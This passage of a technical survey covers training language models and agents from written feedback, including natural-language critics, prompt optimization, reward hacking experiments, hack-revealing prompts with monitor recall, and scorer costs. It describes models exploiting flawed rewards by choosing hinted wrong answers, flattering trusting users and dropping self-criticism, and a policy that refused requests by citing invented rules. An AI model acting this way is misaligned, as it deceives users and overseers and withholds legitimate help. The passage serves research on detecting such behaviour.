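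Restarting from earlier steps accounts for cases where the verifier detects a mistake late or the fault began with a poor but valid choice. If the verifier's advice is so bad that every restart fails, they all get the same score and GRPO makes no update. This protects against harm only in groups where all the restarts fail, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as a guarantee.

Their test on MATH-500 separates the value of the explanation from the value of the restarts.

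| Where the generator restarted | Without written guidance | With written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts | 74.6 | – |
| At the faulty step | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| At the faulty step and every earlier one | 79.1 | 84.6 |

Restarting at the faulty step without an explanation, which gives only the error's location, added just 0.2 points. Explanations added 3.7 points with one restart and 5.5 with several. Using several restarts instead of one added 4.3 points without explanations and 6.1 with them, so choosing where to resume mattered about as much as the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues added step scores to the full method, accuracy fell from 84.6 to 82.6.

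They also compared STRIDE with TANGO, which trains a similar verifier but converts its comments into step scores. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen scored 37.0 after GRPO, 46.1 after TANGO and 51.1 after STRIDE. Llama scored 32.3, 33.5 and 36.0, respectively. Part of STRIDE's lead presumably comes from its restarts. All these tests used reasoning problems, and Zhang and colleagues leave agents that use tools to future work.

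Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, did train agents that act over many turns. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the critic learns a number Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. It learns by moving this estimate towards

r + Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next situation and action. It can therefore learn from single steps, without waiting for the task to end.

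Hong and colleagues replace the number with a short description of what will happen. After an action, the model is given the actual next situation and predicts how the task will go from there. It combines the two into one description, then learns to produce that description from the original situation and action alone. At each step, the critic uses such a forecast to write a judgement of the action. The agent rewrites the action using the judgement, then learns to choose the rewritten action without seeing the judgement. A single language model plays all these roles, with a different prompt for each.

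For the coding agent, the critic might predict that editing the test will make it pass but that a reviewer will reject the change. It would then advise repairing the parser. The critic can learn to give this advice only if the final reward reflects the reviewer's decision and not just the automatic check.

The table compares this method with GRPO and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), whose critic outputs numbers. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

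| Task | Qwen2.5-7B: PPO | Qwen2.5-7B: GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B: written critic | QwQ-32B: PPO | QwQ-32B: GRPO | QwQ-32B: written critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 52.3 | 52.5 | 56.2 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Twenty Questions | 17.2 | 18.4 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| Retail customer service | 31 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 49 | 56 |
| Airline customer service | 14 | 11 | 22 | 41 | 39 | 43 |

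The natural-language critic did best on every multi-turn task, though with the larger model it led PPO in customer service by only 4 and 2 points. The methods also update the policy differently, since PPO reinforces actions the agent took, while Hong and colleagues' method trains the agent to imitate rewritten actions.

A more telling comparison kept the critic's written feedback but used it only to rank several candidate actions, then trained the model to imitate the best one. In retail customer service, the smaller model's success rate was 29 per cent with ranking and 42 per cent when it rewrote its actions. The larger model's rate was 51 per cent with ranking and 56 per cent with rewriting. Much of the benefit apparently came from advice about what to do instead, which is lost in a ranking.

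A numerical critic still predicted outcomes better. Trained on the same 1,280 retail attempts, it explained 41 per cent of the variation in outcomes on new retail tasks, against 33 per cent for the written critic. On airline tasks, the figures were 28 and 26 per cent. Another model first had to turn each written judgement into a probability, which may have lost some information.

The idea of judging single actions in words has a precedent in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, from 2024.

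### When to interrupt

During training, an unnecessary comment mostly wastes computing time. When an agent is at work, it also interrupts a task that may be going well. A simple rule is to interrupt when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the agent is making a mistake, L is the loss that stopping it would prevent, and c is the cost of the interruption. Opening a test file is usually innocent, so p is low. Saving a new expected answer is more suspicious, and L is higher too, because the next test run will produce a misleading pass. The moment after the edit and before that run is a good time to step in.

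When mistakes are rare, most interruptions will be unnecessary even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are mistakes, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the mistakes and 5 per cent of everything else. It makes 67 interruptions, and 49 of them are unnecessary. Each of these takes up someone's attention or the agent's time, and may lead the agent to abandon a correct approach. Unnecessary correction is also a problem in training. Robert and Qader report work by Armandpour and colleagues in which token-by-token teaching helped mainly on failed attempts and added little but noise when the student was already on the right track.

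Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, put a number on the work of supervision. If an overseer watches W of N tasks and intervenes in I of them, the burden is

B = (W + 2I)/N.

Watching 100 of 200 tasks and intervening in 60 gives a burden of 1.1, and reducing the interventions to 10 lowers it to 0.6. Intervening in a task is assumed to be twice as much of a burden as watching one, and mistakes in unwatched tasks add nothing to the burden.

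They studied one mistake, asking a needless question. For example, an agent told to "ship the draft addressed to Sam" asks which draft, although only one fits. The overseer was a fixed rule with access to the right answer, and human annotators agreed closely with its verdicts. Because the rule never intervened by mistake, the experiment measures the effect of an agent's unnecessary questions but not of a monitor's unnecessary interruptions.

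Zavattari and colleagues trained agents from five model families on the overseer's corrections. In nine of ten runs outside Qwen, training all the layers at least halved the interventions and met the limits they had set on side effects. In all three Qwen runs, the agent also began skipping too many necessary questions, although the training data included examples of good behaviour. Training only the layers that controlled the decision fixed this for Qwen but failed on three other families.

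A general written instruction telling the Qwen agent not to ask unnecessary questions did worse. It raised the number of interventions in all three runs, from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82.

The study also shows how easily an overseer can misdiagnose a mistake. In four of the five families, the model's internal activity distinguished clear requests from ambiguous ones even when the agent asked for clarification, so telling the agent that a request was clear would probably have missed the cause. The agent also seemed to be at fault when it repeated a question that the user had already answered, but it stopped doing this once the software showed it its earlier question. It is worth checking whether the agent had the information it needed before writing a correction.

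### Faults that users notice and judges miss

A monitor can correct only the mistakes it detects, and users sometimes notice mistakes it misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) compares revisions that models wrote with and without a user's comment, on responses with planted errors and on real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. The last column covers only the cases where only the revision written with the comment fixed the fault.

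| Responses and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so when it didn't choose the fixed version, it hadn't always preferred the faulty one. The results for planted errors are more reliable, because human annotators agreed well with the automatic check of whether a planted error had been removed, but only weakly with the same check on real conversations.

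Judges did worst on the faults that were hardest to find without help. When Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed version 87.7 per cent of the time for errors it could repair unaided, and 72.2 per cent of the time for errors it could repair only with feedback. A developer who turns such judgements into scores will sometimes reward a response that still contains the fault.

However, some user comments should be left out of training. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan has added a preference, and a model trained on that comment might give everyone vegan recipes. An automatic filter classified only 47.9 per cent of the comments in real conversations as ones that should apply to all users. When a comment does apply to all users, one precaution is to show it to the judge along with the revisions, since the check that recognized the fixes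 also had the comment.

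## Storing lessons as readable instructions

A lesson stored in the agent's standing instructions instead of its weights takes effect at once, and anyone can read, reword or delete it. Prompt optimization automates writing these lessons. One language model, the executor, attempts tasks with the current instructions, and another, the optimizer, rewrites the instructions to raise the score.

### GEPA: growing a pool of prompts

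Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It starts with a pool containing one simple prompt and repeats five steps until a budget of attempts runs out:

1. GEPA samples a prompt from the pool.
2. The executor uses it on a small batch of training tasks.
3. The optimizer reads the prompt, the executor's reasoning and tool calls, the scores, and any text that the evaluation produced, such as compiler errors. It works out in words what went wrong and proposes new instructions.
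4. The executor repeats the batch with the new instructions.
5. If the average score rises, the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate set of validation tasks.

The final result is the prompt with the best average validation score.

The sampling in the first step uses a Pareto set. This set contains every prompt that scores best on at least one validation task, except those that another prompt matches on every task and beats on at least one. Suppose the coding agent has three prompts. Prompt A solves validation tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves tasks 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only task 4. B is dropped because A solves the same tasks and one more, but C stays because A fails task 4. GEPA samples each prompt in proportion to the number of tasks on which it leads, so it picks A three-quarters of the time and C one-quarter. A method that always revised the best overall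 prompt would never revise C. On four tests with Qwen3-8B, Pareto sampling averaged 61.3 points, compared with 54.9 for always revising the best overall prompt.

### Feedback Descent: comparisons with reasons

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses a simpler loop. An evaluator compares the newest version of a text with the best one so far, then gives a preference and a written reason. If it prefers the new version, that version replaces the previous best. Either way, the loop adds the reason to a history, and the optimizer reads the whole history before its next revision.

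To find the reasons when the text is a prompt, the method first sorts training examples by which of the two prompts handled them correctly. A language model then suggests what the examples with different results have in common, and a statistical test discards suggestions that don't match a consistent difference in performance. For the coding agent, one remaining reason might be that the new prompt does better on parsing bugs but worse when the software test is out of date.

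The loop also works on other kinds of text, including chemical formulas. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the feedback given to a language model as it designed molecules to bind to six proteins. A simulator scored each molecule on how well it bound and how much it resembled a drug.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Written feedback on earlier molecules | 9.91 |
| Only whether the newest molecule was better | 8.17 |
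| Nothing (independent attempts) | 8.13 |
| Written feedback shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

A bare preference hardly helped, and adding written feedback to it raised the score by 1.74 points. Individual results were noisy, however. For one protein, the score was 9.28 when a quarter of the comments were shuffled and 10.21 when half were. Besides a reason for the preference, the written feedback listed each molecule's chemical properties, the details of the simulated binding and similar known compounds. The experiment therefore shows the value of all that information, and a table of numbers could have supplied some of it just as well.

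REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules, averaged 8.90. According to Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, Feedback Descent needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulator runs than REINVENT. But Feedback Descent also had a description of each protein and a language model's knowledge of chemistry, so the form of the feedback was one of several differences between the methods.

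### How much better than reinforcement learning?

Both papers compare their methods with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per test, while GEPA was allowed between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Test | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
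| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | – |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | – |

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues summarize this as an average lead of 6 points over GRPO with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Qwen3-8B also rewrote the prompts, so the gain didn't come from a stronger model. Lee and colleagues took their GRPO figures from the GEPA paper, so the two methods' wins over GRPO are not independent.

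Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tests, its lead averages only 0.7 points. In HotpotQA, the system searches for documents twice, and the original instruction for the second search just named its inputs and asked for a query. A GEPA prompt for the same step explained that the first search had already used the original question, so the second should look for whatever was still missing. A few sentences can explain how a system works, whereas GRPO has to learn this from scores. The gap might have been smaller if the developers had started with a more informative prompt. GEPA also had text from the evaluations, which GRPO did not.

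A prompt developed with one model can also improve a different model's performance, which a weight update cannot do. Prompts that GEPA developed entirely with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the six tests from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

### What prompts reveal about a flawed reward

If the reward has a loophole, prompt optimization can learn to exploit it too. For example, if an automatic check accepts edited tests, GEPA might add "If a test fails, change its expected value" to the coding agent's instructions. But a reviewer could find and delete that instruction.

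Biddulph and Carroll tested this idea in three environments where the proxy reward, the imperfect score used in training, favours behaviour that the developer doesn't want:

- In Hinted MMLU, the model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a metadata field that reads "A". The reward favours the hinted answer when there is a hint and the correct answer otherwise. Giving the hinted answer counts as a hack.
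- In Targeted Sycophancy, a simulated user asks about a delusional idea, and summaries of earlier conversations show whether the user trusts AI uncritically. The reward favours agreeing with trusting users and correcting sceptical ones. Agreeing with a trusting user counts as a hack.
- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases, then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader reads this list, so honest criticism can lower the reward. Leaving out the criticism, or immediately retracting all of it, counts as a hack.

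A separate true reward measures what the developer wants. It always favours the correct answer in Hinted MMLU and a reasonable, unsycophantic reply in Targeted Sycophancy. In Word Chain, half of it depends on the quality of the chain, judged without the commentary, and half on whether the model criticized its own work.

The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took turns as optimizer. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning on the same proxy rewards. They measured

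hacking rate = responses that hack / responses where a hack was possible,

monitor recall = hacks that the monitor finds stated in the text / all hacks.

The monitor, GPT-5, read GEPA's optimized prompt. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, it read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If a model takes 80 of 100 opportunities to hack and states the hack in its reasoning in 36 of those cases, its hacking rate is 80 per cent and the monitor's recall is 45 per cent.

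Among models that hacked often, the prompts stated the hack more consistently than the reasoning did in all three environments. One Hinted MMLU prompt told the executor to choose any option marked with a black square, adding, "This rule overrides all facts, logic, and Question text." The reasoning was usually vaguer. One model noted that the user had said the answer was A, tried to understand why, and answered A without saying that it had relied on the user's opinion.

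These prompts were readable even though the optimizer usually received no written feedback, so a developer who has only a numerical reward can also get readable prompts. An optimizer can often infer the reason for a score from the question and answer. The molecule experiment, where bare preferences taught the model almost nothing, was different because a binding score gives little hint of the chemistry behind it.

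### How far to trust the comparison

In two of the environments, language models judged whether a response hacked, and in all three they judged whether a text stated the hack. Two people independently labelled 120 of these decisions. The models agreed with the people 88 per cent of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76 and 0.85 respectively.

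Judging reasoning was harder than judging prompts. Biddulph and Carroll had Claude Opus 5 reassess 500 examples of each, and it disagreed with GPT-5 on 4.2 per cent of the prompts and 18 per cent of the reasoning samples. In Targeted Sycophancy, recall for the reinforcement-learning models that hacked most often was 0.45. If Opus 5 was always right, recall would be about 0.75, and the prompts would have a smaller advantage.

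The choice of environments also favours prompts. All three hacks are simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning, so they need not appear in its chain of thought. More complicated exploits, such as those in coding tasks, often require reasoning that a monitor can catch. Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to be about as revealing as reasoning there, but not necessarily more so.

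The evidence is also partly circular, because three of the four versions of GEPA explicitly asked for hacks, which the optimizers otherwise seemed to avoid recommending. Without that request, the results for Hinted MMLU were almost the same, but in each of the other two environments only one run produced a hacking rate above 60 per cent. In Word Chain, that run's prompts had a recall of 0.32, compared with 0.93 for prompts with similar hacking rates from the runs that asked for hacks, and 0.01 for the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. Prompts therefore still had higher recall than reasoning without the request, but outside Hinted MMLU there is little evidence from ordinary prompt optimization.

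### Deleting the bad lesson

Once a hack is in the prompt, a developer can remove it without retraining. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitization, and they used Gemini 3 Pro to do it in place of a human editor. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt instructed the executor to classify users by trust, affirm the trusting ones and compassionately correct the sceptical ones. The sanitized version dropped the classification and instructed the executor to compassionately correct every user.

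Sanitization lowered the proxy reward, reduced hacking and raised the true reward. In Word Chain, the hacking rate fell from 47 to 25 per cent, and the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

In these runs, the sanitizer was told which hack to look for. Biddulph and Carroll also tried a generic instruction to remove any strategy that exploits a flaw in the scoring. This worked about as well in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, but in Word Chain the hacking rate fell only to 43 per cent and the true reward rose only to 0.41. The sanitizer kept lines such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. A human or model editing the prompt therefore needs to see the task as well.

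Sanitization can also leave in lines that indirectly encourage a hack. In one case, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" remained, and the executor then supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. Sanitization still reduced hacking in such cases but didn't eliminate it.

### Where instructions fall short of training

The table shows the prompts that earned the highest proxy reward in each environment. The ranges for Hinted MMLU cover the best prompt for each of six kinds of hint.

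| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Biddulph and Carroll report the final rewards from reinforcement learning only as lines on a graph. In two of the three environments, those rewards are higher than the reward of any prompt they found. The typical prompt was further behind because some GEPA runs never found a good strategy. However, reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many executor calls to converge. That count excludes the optimizer's calls, which were far fewer but went to much stronger models.

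The gap exists partly because an executor may not follow its instructions. In one version of Hinted MMLU, the hint is a wrong answer that the executor appears to have given earlier, and the user adds, "Don't anchor on your previous response." GEPA's prompts correctly included an instruction to repeat the earlier answer, but the executor often followed the user instead. Deleting the user's sentence raised one prompt's reward from 0.69 to 0.87. Training the weights would have acted on the behaviour directly.

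Other lessons may be hard to put into words, as Biddulph suggests of some strategies in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), a post on an earlier version of the paper. This could explain GRPO's one win over GEPA, on AIME 2025, since an instruction can recommend a method of proof but can't provide much practice in algebra. The evidence is weak, though, because a 6-point lead on a 30-problem exam is less than two problems. A prompt also has limited room, so an agent that needs thousands of separate lessons will need several prompts or some training.

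The prompt may also omit a fault that the executor already had, so a prompt with no hacks in it is evidence about what optimization added but little evidence about the underlying model. In an early version of Word Chain, the executor rarely criticized its own answers, whatever its instructions said. The optimizer therefore had no reason to tell it to avoid criticism, and the hack didn't appear in the prompt.

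### Learning from a trained teacher

One compromise is to find a strategy with reinforcement learning and then record it in a prompt. Biddulph and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the executor as a teacher. They then showed the optimizer the teacher's answers and scores alongside those of the original executor, and asked it for instructions that would reproduce the teacher's behaviour. The developer can remove anything objectionable from the resulting prompt and deploy it with the original executor.

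In Word Chain, the teacher's examples raised the final proxy reward by 0.18. The changes in the other two environments were small and not statistically significant. Adding the teacher's reasoning didn't reliably help and may have hurt in Word Chain, so the method could suit a teacher whose reasoning is unreadable or missing.

This approach still requires a full reinforcement learning run. The prompt also contains only what the optimizer could infer from the teacher's answers, and anything it missed stays hidden in the teacher's weights. A reader of Biddulph's post proposed the reverse step, training the sanitized prompt into the model so that it wouldn't have to process a long prompt on every task. The developer would keep a readable record of the intended lesson but would again have to test what the model had learned.

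### Shortening the prompt

Optimized prompts tend to accumulate instructions that do nothing, which makes the important ones harder to spot. To shorten a prompt, Biddulph and Carroll have a language model divide it into segments and propose sets of segments to delete. They test five proposals in each of 20 rounds, then keep the versions with the best reward for their length.

In every environment, prompts could be shortened by more than half and keep at least 95 per cent of their reward, with no drop in monitor recall. Some could be shortened further with a slightly greater loss. One prompt for Hinted MMLU went from 742 characters to 208, and its proxy reward fell from 0.90 to 0.87. The short version still contained the instruction for the executor to copy the answer from any validation code "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy".

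Even a short, readable prompt can have effects that a reader wouldn't predict. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at AIME problems without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary request to put the answer in a fixed format. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

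## Costs, and how to need fewer expert comments

Written feedback can increase spending on any human expert's time, the tokens a monitor reads, the tokens it writes, and the computing power used in training. On long agent tasks, the tokens the monitor writes are usually the smallest of these four costs.

### What a monitor costs

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent for 100 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. That makes 51,200 attempts in total, each 20,000 tokens long. A monitor reads every attempt once, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

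| What the monitor writes | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score (5 tokens) | $1,024 | $1 | $1,025 |
| A correction (50 tokens) | $1,024 | $13 | $1,037 |
| A critique (800 tokens) | $1,024 | $205 | $1,229 |
| Reasoning, then a score (2,000 tokens) | $1,024 | $512 | $1,536 |

Replacing the score with a short correction raises the cost by about 1 per cent, and replacing it with a critique raises it by 20 per cent. At these prices, the monitor would have to write a fifth as many tokens as it reads, or 4,000 per attempt, for writing to cost as much as reading. Writing can cost more than reading when the monitor judges short outputs. A 1,000-word story is about 1,300 tokens, so reading 51,200 stories costs $67, and writing an 800-token critique of each costs three times as much.

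The last row applies to judges that reason before grading. Their developers pay for the reasoning whether or not they keep it. Asking such a judge to end with a 50-token correction adds $13 to a $1,536 bill.

Frequent comments can cost far more than long ones. If the monitor comments after every 1,000 tokens and rereads the whole record each time, it reads 210,000 tokens per attempt, which raises the cost of reading to $10,752. Caching, which reuses the computation for text the monitor has already read, removes much of this increase.

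Running a judge also takes hardware. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against judges that reasoned before scoring but passed on only the score. They used four machines to train the policy and another four to run the judge, for up to about 120 hours.

A judge can work while the policy is still generating other attempts, which saves waiting time but no computation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added two tasks to each training step: comparing critiques with human ones and updating an auxiliary scorer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the tasks lengthened a step from 156 to 289 seconds when they ran one after another, but only to 196 seconds when they overlapped. For a 32-billion-parameter model, overlapping kept the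 increase to 17 per cent.

Learning from a comment often costs more than the comment itself. SDPO needs one extra pass over an existing attempt, while training on revisions needs a new attempt. In the coding example, a 50-token correction could require generating another 20,000 tokens.

### What an expert's time costs

A 20,000-token record is about 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Paying experts $100 an hour to read all 51,200 attempts would cost $5.1 million, about 5,000 times as much as the monitor.

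People, like monitors, spend most of their effort reading. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who compared two long answers to a difficult question about a document. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the task took 455 seconds, or 9 per cent longer. At $100 an hour, the extra detail adds $1 to the $11.64 cost of the choice.

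The detail was worth much more than that in training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, then learned to prefer each new version to the one before. Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating of 1,634, compared with 1,465 for a model that learned from the plain choices. The 169-point gap implies the first model's answer would win about 73 per cent of the time, but the gap's confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. Detailed feedback also produced more training pairs, 1,303 against 277, but this explains little of the gain. When CH-Wang and colleagues used only 277 of the 1,303 pairs, the rating was still 1,620. Annotators gave most of their reasons by ticking boxes, and free text was optional, so the study is better evidence for specific feedback than for free-form prose.

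The comments people write tend to be short. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators judged feedback on stories and could add their own comments. They took a median of 82 seconds per example, and their comments averaged 56.5 characters, or about ten words.

A short comment helps little if the model cannot interpret it. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) asked 26 people to teach a simulated robot a hidden route across a grid. In each run, participants either chose the better of two routes or wrote a comment, which GPT-4o translated into labels for individual squares. After four rounds, the robot followed the route exactly in 25.5 per cent of runs when the writers had instructions on what to write. It never did so when they had no instructions or when participants only chose between routes.

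The instructions changed what people wrote but not the length of their comments, which averaged about 17 words in both groups. One person without instructions wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the robot could see neither the path nor the star. The instructions told people to refer to numbered steps and to furniture that the robot knew about. The experiment counted rounds of feedback and did not compare the time each kind took. The robot was also a simple planner with a table of rewards, so the 25.5 per cent is weak evidence about language models. Still, a page of guidance for commenters takes little enough effort to try anywhere.

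### A cheap scorer that learns from the expert

In the May 2026 paper *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton studied tasks where an expert can judge quality but has time for only a small share of the outputs. A strong model stood in for the expert, and a weaker model did the routine scoring. Their procedure is a loop:

1. The expert critiques and scores a sample of the policy's outputs.
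2. The developer uses this material to improve the weak scorer.
3. The policy trains on the weak scorer's grades until over-optimization sets in, meaning that those grades still rise while the expert's would fall.
4. The expert assesses a sample of the policy's new outputs, the developer updates the scorer, and training resumes.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The experts graded the stories and plans from 0 to 100.

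Ye and Benton report results as the performance gap recovered, the share of the improvement from full expert supervision that a cheaper method achieves:

performance gap recovered = (S − S₀)/(S_E − S₀),

where S₀ is the starting score, S_E is the score after training with the expert grading every output, and S is the score with the cheaper method. The expert supplies all three scores. If full supervision raises the average grade from 60 to 80 and the cheaper method raises it to 67, the method recovers 7/20, or 35 per cent.

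They improved the weak scorer in two ways. The first changed only its prompt, by adding examples of the expert's assessments or a rubric. To write the rubric, a language model compared the expert's critiques with the scorer's critiques of the same outputs and looked for what the scorer had missed. The second was to fine-tune the scorer on the expert's assessments.

| Policy | How the scorer learned | Gap recovered | Reduction in expert samples |
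|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (stories) | Rubric or examples | Up to 35% | 50-fold |
| Qwen3-8B (stories) | Fine-tuning | 80% | Up to 20-fold |
| Qwen3-8B (stories) | Fine-tuning | 100% | 3-fold |
| Haiku 4.5 (research plans) | Rubric or examples | Up to 35% | 30-fold |
| Haiku 4.5 (research plans) | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10-fold |

Rubrics are readable and need few samples, but they recovered only about a third of the gap. In the Haiku setting, rubrics and examples generally did no better than the weak scorer with its original prompt, so the expert's comments probably contributed little to the 35 per cent recovered there.

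Fine-tuning closed the gap but needs a large first batch. In the story setting, fine-tuning on a small number of samples made the scorer agree less with the expert, and Ye and Benton recommend starting with between 1,000 and 10,000. Their lightest version for stories used 3,000 at first and 1,500 at each update. The version that closed the whole gap was the heaviest, with 20,000 at first and 10,000 at each update. With one update, reading the stories alone at 250 words a minute would take 300 hours for the lightest version and 2,000 hours for the heaviest. A twentyfold reduction from having an expert grade everything can still leave more work than most experts would accept.

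Both the number of samples and the updates to the scorer mattered. Ye and Benton restarted the policy's training from the beginning with scorers from different rounds. The second- and third-round scorers recovered the full gap, but the first-round scorer, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. Comments on the policy's later work evidently taught the scorer about faults that the early stories didn't show.

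### Did the comments matter, or only the scores?

Ye and Benton also varied what the scorer learned from. In the most informative test, the weak scorer used the expert's material on a story to write its own assessment, and was then trained to produce that assessment from the story alone. One version of the scorer received the expert's critique, grade, and reasoning about the grade, while another received only the critique. Both recovered about 80 per cent of the gap from the same number of samples, so the grades added nothing measurable to the comments.

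A third scorer learned only to predict the expert's grades. The policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every update. This scorer had more samples than the other two (20,000 at first, compared with 3,000), so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure.

However, the third scorer also produced its grade directly from a numerical output layer, while the other two wrote an assessment first. Reasoning before grading may have made them harder to fool, regardless of what they had learned from. The expert also based each grade on its critique, so the critique probably revealed the grade, which a person's ten-word comment might not do. Each method had only one or two runs, and no human experts took part.

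The experiments by Liu and colleagues help with the first of these problems. They too used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the expert. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges, then trained policies on the judges' scores. Policies soon over-optimized against judges that gave a score directly. Policies trained with judges that had learned to reproduce the expert's reasoning earned high grades from the expert, even when the judge had 4 billion parameters and the direct scorer had 14 billion. Judges that reasoned before scoring but had learned only from the expert's scores were less effective, which suggests that the content of the expert's reasoning matters, not just the extra thinking time.

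However, the expert model sometimes gave high grades to poor work. One Llama policy learned to refuse requests, claim that they broke a rule it had invented, and declare the refusals appropriate. The expert model rated these responses highly, as did GPT-4.1 on a separate test. A scorer that closely copies a stand-in expert will also copy its errors. Neither study can show how often a human expert would have caught them.

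### Checking a scorer before training

Testing a scorer with a full training run is expensive. Ye and Benton propose a cheaper check based on advantages. Under GRPO, a scorer that rates everything ten points too high does no harm, because the advantages don't change.

Suppose a small training step changes the probability of each output y in proportion to its advantage under the weak scorer, A_weak. The expected change in the expert's reward is then approximately

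ΔJ ≈ η × E[R_expert × A_weak],

where η is the step size and R_expert is the expert's score. The change is positive if the outputs that the weak scorer prefers tend to be those that the expert scores highly. Advantage correlation measures this tendency. It is the correlation between the expert's advantages and the weak scorer's for outputs to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

Suppose the expert gives four stories on one topic 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the weak scorer gives them 62, 60, 70 and 68. The expert's advantages are −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the weak scorer's are −3, −5, 5 and 3. The correlation between the two sets of advantages is 0.76. The weak scorer uses a much narrower range and reverses the order within both the top two and the bottom two, but it separates the better two stories from the worse two.

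Comparing stories within a topic matters because a scorer that gives all sea stories high scores and all war stories low ones could agree well with the expert across the whole collection, if the expert had the same preference. Such a scorer might be unable to tell a good sea story from a bad one, which would make it useless for training.

The check needs about 1,000 samples to measure the correlation cleanly, which is a third of the first batch in the lightest fine-tuning version. The correlation also falls during training, and it falls faster for scorers that are easy to exploit. Even a positive correlation doesn't guarantee progress. Ye and Benton's estimates overwhelmingly predicted improvement, including at times when the expert's grades were falling. They suggest that faults such as incoherence or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly, which an approximation based on small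 steps would miss.

Liu and colleagues measured how well their judges agreed with the expert on a fixed set of 738 examples. After fine-tuning, judges that reasoned and judges that scored directly had much more similar levels of agreement than before, but they produced very different policies. Advantage correlation is therefore most useful for choosing between scorers built in similar ways, and for deciding during training when to ask the expert for more comments.

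### Stretching human critiques over more data

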